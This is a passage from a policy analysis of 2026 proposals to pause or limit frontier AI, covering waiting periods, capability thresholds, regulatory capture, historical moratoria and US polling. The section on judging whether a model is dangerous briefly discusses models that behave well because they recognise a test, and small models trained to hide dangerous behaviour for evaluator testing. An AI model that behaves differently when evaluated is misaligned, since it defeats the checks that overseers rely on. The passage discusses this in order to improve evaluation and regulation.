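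Amodei wants the wait to last 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency extend it considerably. The wait would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones, according to his remarks in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic's two updates of Fable between June and November came about 11 weeks apart on average, so the rule might barely change the current pace of releases.

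If AI cut the time to build each generation to two weeks, a 90-day wait would limit a company to three or four generations a year instead of 26. But the rule does not limit how much each generation improves on the last. If better research methods doubled the gain from each one, progress would double with the same number of generations. Yoon is therefore right that the wait alone permits a large acceleration. Amodei's fifth principle might prevent it, but only if the safety thresholds are strict.

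A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" alone. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait, not just with its immediate predecessor. Exempting safety research, as Anthropic does from its own 14-day wait, causes another problem because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Embedded evaluators might notice if a company applied the exemption too broadly.

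### The limits proposed by Altman and Brockman

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would allow AI to advance somewhat beyond the roughly human level at which Sanders and Casar would ban it. They say society must decide how far, but not through which institution.

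Their other principle requires proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. It relies partly on perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

Equally good models can get different perplexity scores if their developers split text into pieces differently. For example, if two models give a passage the same overall probability, and the one that splits it into 100 pieces has a perplexity of 4, the one that splits it into 50 has a perplexity of 16. Regulators could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character and testing every model on the same secret passages.

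According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. Much recent progress comes from such methods, so a model could still become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published over time, because they come from the company's internal code.

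InfoCom also notes that the statement does not specify what role governments would have. In 2023 OpenAI had at least mentioned an international authority with inspection powers.

| Proposal | If officials do nothing | What can stop a model | Who decides | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | The pause continues; later, no deployment | The ban, the pause or a refused approval | A new department | Not covered in the summary |
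| Amodei, June | A tested model can go on sale | Unacceptable risk in four areas | The government, using outside tests | States keep their powers unless a strong federal law passes |
| Anthropic's October draft | A tested model can go on sale | An imminent catastrophe of three kinds | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |
| Amodei, November | The basic waiting period still applies | A failed test, a missed threshold or the wait | The government; an agency can extend the wait | States largely free to go further |
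| Altman and Brockman | Not specified | Too few safeguards at a threshold | Not specified | Not mentioned |

### Can anyone tell which model is dangerous?

All these plans except the permanent ban depend at some point on a judgement about a particular model or its safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued on 30 November that such case-by-case regulation must fail. According to Common Dreams, they reason that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so a regulator would approve some dangerous models, and their developers could continue with an official "stamp of approval".

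The tests of Astra support the first part of this argument, since Apollo Research did not consider the model's good behaviour in them substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But an imperfect test may still be better than none. Suppose that each new model has a one-in-20 chance of being catastrophically dangerous, independently of the others, and that the tests wrongly reject one safe model in ten. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 approved models is dangerous.

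| Share of dangerous models that the tests catch | Chance that at least one of 20 approved models is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No tests | 64% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models removes about two-thirds of the risk. It still leaves a one-in-five chance of disaster after 20 approvals, which no aviation regulator would accept. Westover and Sheffield's objection is strongest when nobody knows the catch rate. If models behave well because they recognise a test, the regulator may believe the third row applies when the second does. Companies may then take more risks because they trust the approval.

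One reply is that knowing when it is safe to resume training also requires being able to recognise a dangerous model. This is a good objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause would end as soon as the new department had a process for reviewing models. The department would then approve models case by case, which is the system Westover and Sheffield reject.

The reply is weaker against a pause that lasts until the tests improve. Researchers can train small models to hide dangerous behaviour and measure how often evaluators find it without being told what it is. Governments could require evaluators to succeed in, say, 99 of 100 attempts before allowing frontier training again. Nobody would need to judge an untested frontier model in the meantime, and a mistake would delay a useful product instead of releasing a dangerous one. But success with small models might not carry over to larger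 ones, so the first approvals after the pause would still be risky. And if the tests never became good enough, the pause would become permanent.

People who agree that the tests are poor still disagree about what to do until they improve. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, told Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that developers need to pause only if they have evidence that a model is dangerous. The forum post *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that because nobody can tell how dangerous new models are, waiting until we are confident means starting a pause much too late. Schuett's rule works if warning signs come early and people can read them. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 offers some support for it, since the attack was a visible warning that killed nobody, but other dangers may come without warning.

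### Who controls the regulator?

Whoever has the power to approve models becomes a target for influence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Size thresholds partly answer the second complaint. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Small start-ups would therefore be exempt, but a company that grew would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival to Anthropic.

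Who chooses the evaluators may matter more. If developers choose and pay them, an evaluator who finds too many problems may lose customers, even if no fee depends on a particular result. The regulator could instead assign evaluators at random and charge developers a fixed fee. The Tribune raises a similar concern that AI companies would have too much influence over how a public-private oversight body proposed by Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, is run.

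The regulator would also need experts, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies. Some of those it hired might hope to return to their old employers, which would create a conflict of interest. Longer bans on taking industry jobs after leaving the regulator would reduce that conflict but make recruitment harder.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment protects speech from the American government, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publishing. Around 2000, federal appeals courts accepted that computer code can be protected speech, but they have not settled whether a model's weights are. A rule that forbids publishing weights without approval would be the most open to challenge. A rule that limits how many chips a company may use for training looks more like industry regulation.

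In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and justify any ban they wanted to impose. If judges applied the same principle to AI models, the October draft would be easier to defend than the Sanders–Casar bill, because the draft makes the government persuade a judge. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that an international agreement could import foreign restrictions on speech. The danger seems limited, since American courts do not let treaties override the Bill of Rights.

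The criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill raise a different problem, because a criminal law must tell people clearly enough what it forbids. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could argue that nobody knows what it means to match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability or computation.

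States have less freedom than Congress to regulate AI. Courts interpret the Constitution as preventing states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawfare argues that state rules on training are legally vulnerable because developers do not train a separate version for each state, so one state's rule changes the product for the whole country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers in other states, but Lawfare considers that case too different to protect rules on AI training. A state could regulate which models companies offer to its own residents with less legal risk. Congress can regulate training nationwide, and it can also override state rules without replacing them with equally strong ones.

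## Moratoria in other fields of science and technology

Nobody has tried the halts described in the bills and essays of 2026, so both sides of the debate look for evidence in other fields. Four earlier halts are often cited or are directly relevant to AI.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A few kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Nuclear explosions by three states | US federal funding for some virus experiments | One chatbot in one country |
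| Who agreed | Biologists, after an open letter | Each government, by its own announcement | The US government alone | A regulator gave the order and OpenAI obeyed |
| Who could check | Colleagues, informally | Each side's own detectors | The funding agency | Anyone in Italy |
| What people learned | How to match precautions to risk | How hard small underground tests are to detect | What experts thought of the risks and benefits | What OpenAI could change in four weeks |
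| How it ended | A conference, then federal guidelines | Soviet tests, then American ones | A new review procedure | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions |

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. These experiments included inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. The group feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Other work in molecular biology continued.

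In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in mid-1976.

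*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits this approach with decades of research without a documented public health incident, and quotes Berg's 2008 account. But most of that record comes from the years after the halt, which lasted only about seven months before the conference. The record also can't show whether the precautions prevented accidents or the experiments were safer than people had feared. The NIH increasingly came to think the experiments were safer, and began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s.

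*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) claims that everyone observed the moratorium. That may be true, but nobody inspected laboratories to check. Compliance became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work.

Many participants remember Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government, but the historian Susan Wright and other critics argue that the organisers treated a political question as one of laboratory safety. The meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, and scientists kept most of the decisions for themselves.

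### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear powers had much less reason to trust each other. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, only days after finishing its largest series of tests so far. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect explosions above about five kilotons. The United States then hurried through one more series. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, but they had signed no treaty.

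Talks on a nuclear test ban treaty stalled over verification. According to ADST (2016), which records the history of American diplomacy, the United States and Britain insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to rely on detectors outside each country's borders. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

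The American promise not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. He also said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume testing for another year and a half.

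On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of nuclear tests that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Weapons work saved up during the halt may explain part of this surge, much as the overhang argument would predict after a pause in AI. The Berlin crisis, during which East Germany started building the wall in August 1961, probably explains part of it too.

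Accounts differ on who was to blame for the end of the moratorium. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history on the website Atomic Archive, says the Soviet Union ended it. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, point to pressure for testing on both sides. Historians also disagree about Eisenhower. An essay in *Populo Volume 2 Issue 2* calls the moratorium a significant diplomatic victory for him, but it cites a 2003 article by Martha Smith-Norris subtitled "Another Challenge to Revisionism". The revisionists are historians who judge Eisenhower's presidency more favourably than earlier writers did.

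In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that avoided the dispute over inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests. Time records that the Soviet Union had refused an American plan to begin with an atmospheric ban in February 1960. Public alarm about fallout from the new tests helped revive the idea. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

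### The gain-of-function pause

In some gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH let 10 of them resume before it ended.

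The NIH could easily enforce the pause because it controlled the funding, but privately funded laboratories and other countries could continue. During the pause, the government formally assessed the research's risks and benefits. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a new framework for deciding what to fund. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes the framework as a condition for ending the pause. Under the framework, independent experts had to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal to make a likely pandemic virus more dangerous before HHS reviewed it.

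The pause therefore ended as planned, with a replacement rule in place, but HHS later listed only three projects that it had reviewed under the new framework, and the pause had already covered two of them. Either few scientists proposed dangerous work or the framework defined it too narrowly. When the framework came out, CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts still wanted to know how researchers could responsibly publish their results. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause in funding until the government had written a stricter policy.

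### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, and argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the government, according to The Decoder (2023). The order did not affect ChatGPT in other countries.

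The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block suspended. These included explaining how it used personal data, letting people object to that use and correct or delete false information about themselves, and asking users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

The other two conditions, a plan for stronger age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, fell due after that. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for alleged violations that included not running the campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March 2026 because OpenAI had by then set up an Irish subsidiary, so the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's regulator. The Garante had much more power over OpenAI while the company was waiting to get back into the market.

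The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the annulled fine was the only final decision on ChatGPT's launch under European data protection law. It still describes the block as effective because OpenAI changed its product within weeks. Its second example is from Ireland, where the regulator persuaded Meta in June 2024 to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object.

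### What the block did to programmers

Because the block began suddenly and applied to one country, economists could use it to measure what people lose when a government blocks an AI tool. Two teams studied users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Both compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among users in nearby countries over the same period, so that events affecting all of them, such as the approach of Easter, would not distort the result.

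*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no clear effect on overall output, while *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a fall in output.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the block and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
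| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| All users | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | About 2 percentage points more likely to produce something, from a base of 23% | Down 15.2% |
| More experienced users | No clear change in output, but slightly less likely to close reported problems | No clear change |

Italians in Bonabi and colleagues' data made about six contributions a week on average, so a 6.4 per cent fall is less than half a contribution a week. The researchers also found that programmers took up fewer new programming languages during the block, though the evidence for this is weaker.

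The two studies contradict each other most directly on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down by making mistakes they couldn't spot. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Bonabi and colleagues reply that a few days is too short a period to judge, because programmers work in longer cycles of design, testing and feedback.

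The difference in study length can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures show a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week of the block, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also measured output and defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter. Neither result is reliable enough to establish how the block affected beginners.

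*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of their study, reported that output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure refers only to the chance that users who listed an employer or other organisation would release a finished piece of software. Broader measures showed no clear fall, and the 2024 paper replaced this version.

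Some Italians also bypassed the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply, and GitHub's AI coding tool, Copilot, stayed available. Both studies may therefore underestimate the harm from losing AI altogether. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so a similar block would probably disrupt more work today. But these harms come from withdrawing a product, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not from pausing training.

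### What frontier AI shares with these cases

A moratorium might be more likely to hold and end well if few actors are involved, their activity is visible, commercial stakes are low, and a rule to replace it is ready in time.

| | Few actors | Visible activity | Weak commercial stakes | Replacement rule ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly few | Mostly after publication | Yes, at first | Yes, in outline |
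| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes, except small underground tests | Yes, but military stakes were high | No |
| Gain-of-function research | One main funder | To the funder | Mostly | Yes |
| ChatGPT in Italy | One company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI training | Yes, for now | Partly | No | No |

Few actors develop frontier AI for now, but that advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Outsiders can see only part of what developers do, because without chip monitoring they can't tell training from the use of a finished model. Governments faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests and left them out of the 1963 test ban treaty. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can easily see might leave out internal deployment.

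Commercial stakes are the clearest difference from the two biological cases. Homeland Security News Wire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. Yet OpenAI obeyed the Garante within days, partly because it wanted its Italian customers back. The profit motive can help a regulator who controls market access and sets conditions the company can meet, but it works against a voluntary pause.

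The three halts with a replacement rule ended in an orderly way, and the nuclear moratorium, which had none, collapsed. Four cases are too few to show that the rule made the difference, especially since the nuclear moratorium was also the only one between hostile states. Still, a replacement rule is the feature that governments can most easily supply. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that current provisions for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect how to restart them in an orderly way. OpenAI wrote its conditions for restarting during its August halt, and the Garante took 12 days to publish its own, so restart conditions can be written quickly when the demands are modest. Deciding when it is safe to train a more capable model would take much longer.

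In these respects, frontier AI looks more like nuclear testing than like recombinant DNA. A few powerful rivals are developing it, their activity is hard to verify completely, and whoever gets ahead stands to gain a great deal.

### Choosing the analogy

People who argue from history often choose their cases after reaching a conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses Asilomar to show that research can continue under careful controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their pause button on nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons control, financial regulation and emergency mobilisation. An opponent could point to the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, or to the gene-edited babies born in China in 2018, three years after leading scientists had called such experiments irresponsible.

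Suppose 20 moratoria took place in the past century and half of them held. A supporter of an AI pause could list five that held, and an opponent could list five that failed. Every example would be accurate, but readers could not learn from either list that the success rate was 50 per cent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the opposite lessons scholars draw from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Some conclude that rivals will never consider a plan fair if it preserves one country's lead. Others are encouraged that governments seriously discussed such a radical plan, and think a new technology may briefly make plans like it possible again.

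The four halts compared here are not a random sample. Each was public and well documented, so they can't represent research that scientists quietly abandoned or appeals that everyone ignored, which would include the open letter of 2023. To estimate how often moratoria work, researchers would need to list every call for one in a given field before looking at how each turned out.

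## Surveys of the public and of experts

Campaigners can choose polls as selectively as they choose historical examples. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban was chosen by 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation but by only 21 per cent when it was mandatory safety standards, so supporters and opponents of a pause can both quote the survey accurately.

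Campaigners also tend to conflate four attitudes: unease about AI, support for regulating it, support for halting its development, and opposition to a data centre nearby. A person can hold any of these without the others. The polls below cover only Americans, so they can't show whether people elsewhere would accept a global halt.

### Unease about AI

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. When Pew asked in 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited.

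Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre partly run by the Associated Press, 64 per cent thought the pace too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February survey in which 63 per cent said "too quickly" and 16 per cent said they were not sure.

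Other measures of unease change a great deal if people can avoid taking sides. The polling company Ipsos ran two surveys within weeks of each other. In the September survey, for Reuters, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 per cent thought the effect was positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the October survey, for ABC News and the Washington Post, almost everyone chose a side, with 57 per cent calling AI bad for society and 42 per cent calling it good (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Many of the 57 per cent probably have no firm opinion. Half of the October respondents also said AI was good for them personally.

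### Support for regulation

Most Americans favour regulating AI, almost regardless of how the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute asked eight versions of a question about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development.

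But someone who thinks the government does too little to regulate AI might be satisfied with a disclosure law or might want licensing. On the question closest to licensing, voters preferred a formal review, like the one for new drugs, to a light touch by 68 to 20 per cent. The choices did not include a disclosure law that required outside audits, like the one in Illinois.

Many people also want the government to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. A new licensing agency would therefore have to earn the trust of many people who had wanted one.

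### Support for a halt

About two-thirds of people support a pause when pollsters describe it on its own. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a question from summer 2025 that introduced the idea as a proposal from "some experts". In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams published the result. The table lists these polls with the Reuters question on slowing down and the two from the AI Policy Institute.

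| Poll | Sample | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
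| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

Data for Progress published its poll result the week after Sanders and Casar announced the bill but before they introduced it in Congress, so voters judged a description of it. The poll asked voters to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show which part they supported.

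The AI Policy Institute's "outright ban" was a pause with a very demanding condition, since it would have ended once research had proved the systems safe. The drop from 63 to 21 per cent suggests that many people who choose a halt mainly want somebody to control AI. However, the wording of the second comparison favours standards. Voters read that the standards would include safeguards to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, but a pause looks unnecessary to anyone who assumes the safeguards will work.

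Many people may also use "pause" loosely to mean going more slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 per cent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37 per cent must have supported both. They may have wanted a halt first and slow development afterwards, or not have distinguished between the two. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults in September 2026 about both slowing and stopping AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most wanted it to slow down and very few wanted it to stop.

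Surveys find the largest majorities when they ask only whether people agree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, about four times the share who chose the ban over standards. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that in a March Ipsos poll, 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76 per cent agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advance.

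Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about the same policy in both directions. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an academic survey, includes one statement in favour of regulation that slows AI and one against it, which helps to correct for people who agree with everything. Its measure of support for bans has a different weakness, because it averages answers about three separate policies, on smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient robots, into one score.

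A steady majority for a pause would show only that the policy was popular. Respondents can't know whether China would admit inspectors or whether safety researchers would use the time well. Pollsters also rarely ask them to choose among a pause, licensing, staged release and a disclosure law, which is the choice legislators face.

### Opposition to local data centres

Opposition to local data centres can grow while opinions about AI stay much the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* compares two surveys taken about four months apart, the second of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Opposition to a data centre nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share who expected AI to harm the country stayed near 39 per cent, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed near 68 per cent.

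Energy bills explain some of the opposition to data centres. In a Politico poll, 37 per cent supported a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12 per cent if it added $50 (RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). In another survey, only 14 per cent named a negative view of AI itself as their main worry (RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*).

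The two attitudes are partly related. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for the AI inside, and 57 per cent chose the ban. That fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included safety rules for the AI and job protections such as retraining, so the fall does not measure the effect of safety rules alone. Common Dreams calls the result on the Sanders–Casar bill consistent with polls on local data centres. Both proposals are popular, but many people who want to keep a data centre out of their town may have no opinion about training frontier models.

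### Questions that mention China, medicine or jobs

Mentioning foreign competition has no obvious effect on support for caution in the published polls, although opponents of a slowdown often warn that China would overtake the United States. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, in response to a question that did not mention rivals. In December 2025 a Fox News poll question mentioned China, and about eight in ten voters still preferred careful development to rapid development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite.

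These polls used different samples and wordings, which could hide an effect of several points from mentioning China. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to mention China to a random half of respondents and keep the question otherwise the same. The idea of staying ahead may also confuse people who think their country is already behind. In June, both men and women were more likely to name China than the United States as the more advanced country in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

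These three questions don't cover what the United States should do if China refuses to stop. Someone can care more about safety than about winning and still oppose a pause that only American companies observe.

Medical benefits get much less attention in these questions. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research. Axios' question mentioned "breakthroughs", but people who imagined a cancer treatment might answer differently from those who imagined a better phone assistant, who would lose little from a delay. Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI rules, found that 79 per cent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, 2025). The two questions describe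 different policies, so the prospect of slower progress may explain only part of the gap. The Politico poll is a better model because it kept the project the same and changed only the stated trade-off.

Jobs can be a reason to oppose AI or to support it. In the October ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. But Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* lists well-paid union jobs among the most appealing benefits of building data centres. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a priority. A pause on training would do little for workers whose employers can replace them with existing models.

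### Party, age and income

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI, but the parties are closer on what to do about it. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. In the Data for Progress poll, 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar bill. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

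Polls differ on which age group worries most about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 and 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited. In the October ABC poll, by contrast, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

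The way pollsters find respondents may explain some of this. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people volunteer to join, which are often less reliable for young adults. YouGov, which also uses volunteers, found in late spring that adults under 45 were slightly more likely than older people to accept AI's pace. ABC and AP-NORC used panels of randomly selected people. They also ran their surveys after the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slowdown, so young people may have changed their minds by then. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that their concern was already rising by June.

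Income makes less difference than party or age. In the October poll, majorities in every income group saw a high risk of job losses, and similar majorities expected economic inequality to grow.

### How much the issue matters

A person can call AI safety very important without letting it affect their vote. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, which is a prediction about politics rather than a statement of their own priorities. In September, 69 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Neither figure shows how AI compares with prices, health care or immigration. To find that out, pollsters would have to ask people to rank the issues together.

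Household costs rank high among the worries people connect with AI. In the Politico poll, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses. A candidate in the 2026 midterms who promised lower bills could therefore appeal to many worried voters without taking a position on frontier training.

### What experts think

In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025 (Noetel, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists, according to MIT Sloan's *International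 AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). People willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk probably worry about it more than the average AI researcher.

The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* defines a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so an event far short of human extinction can qualify.

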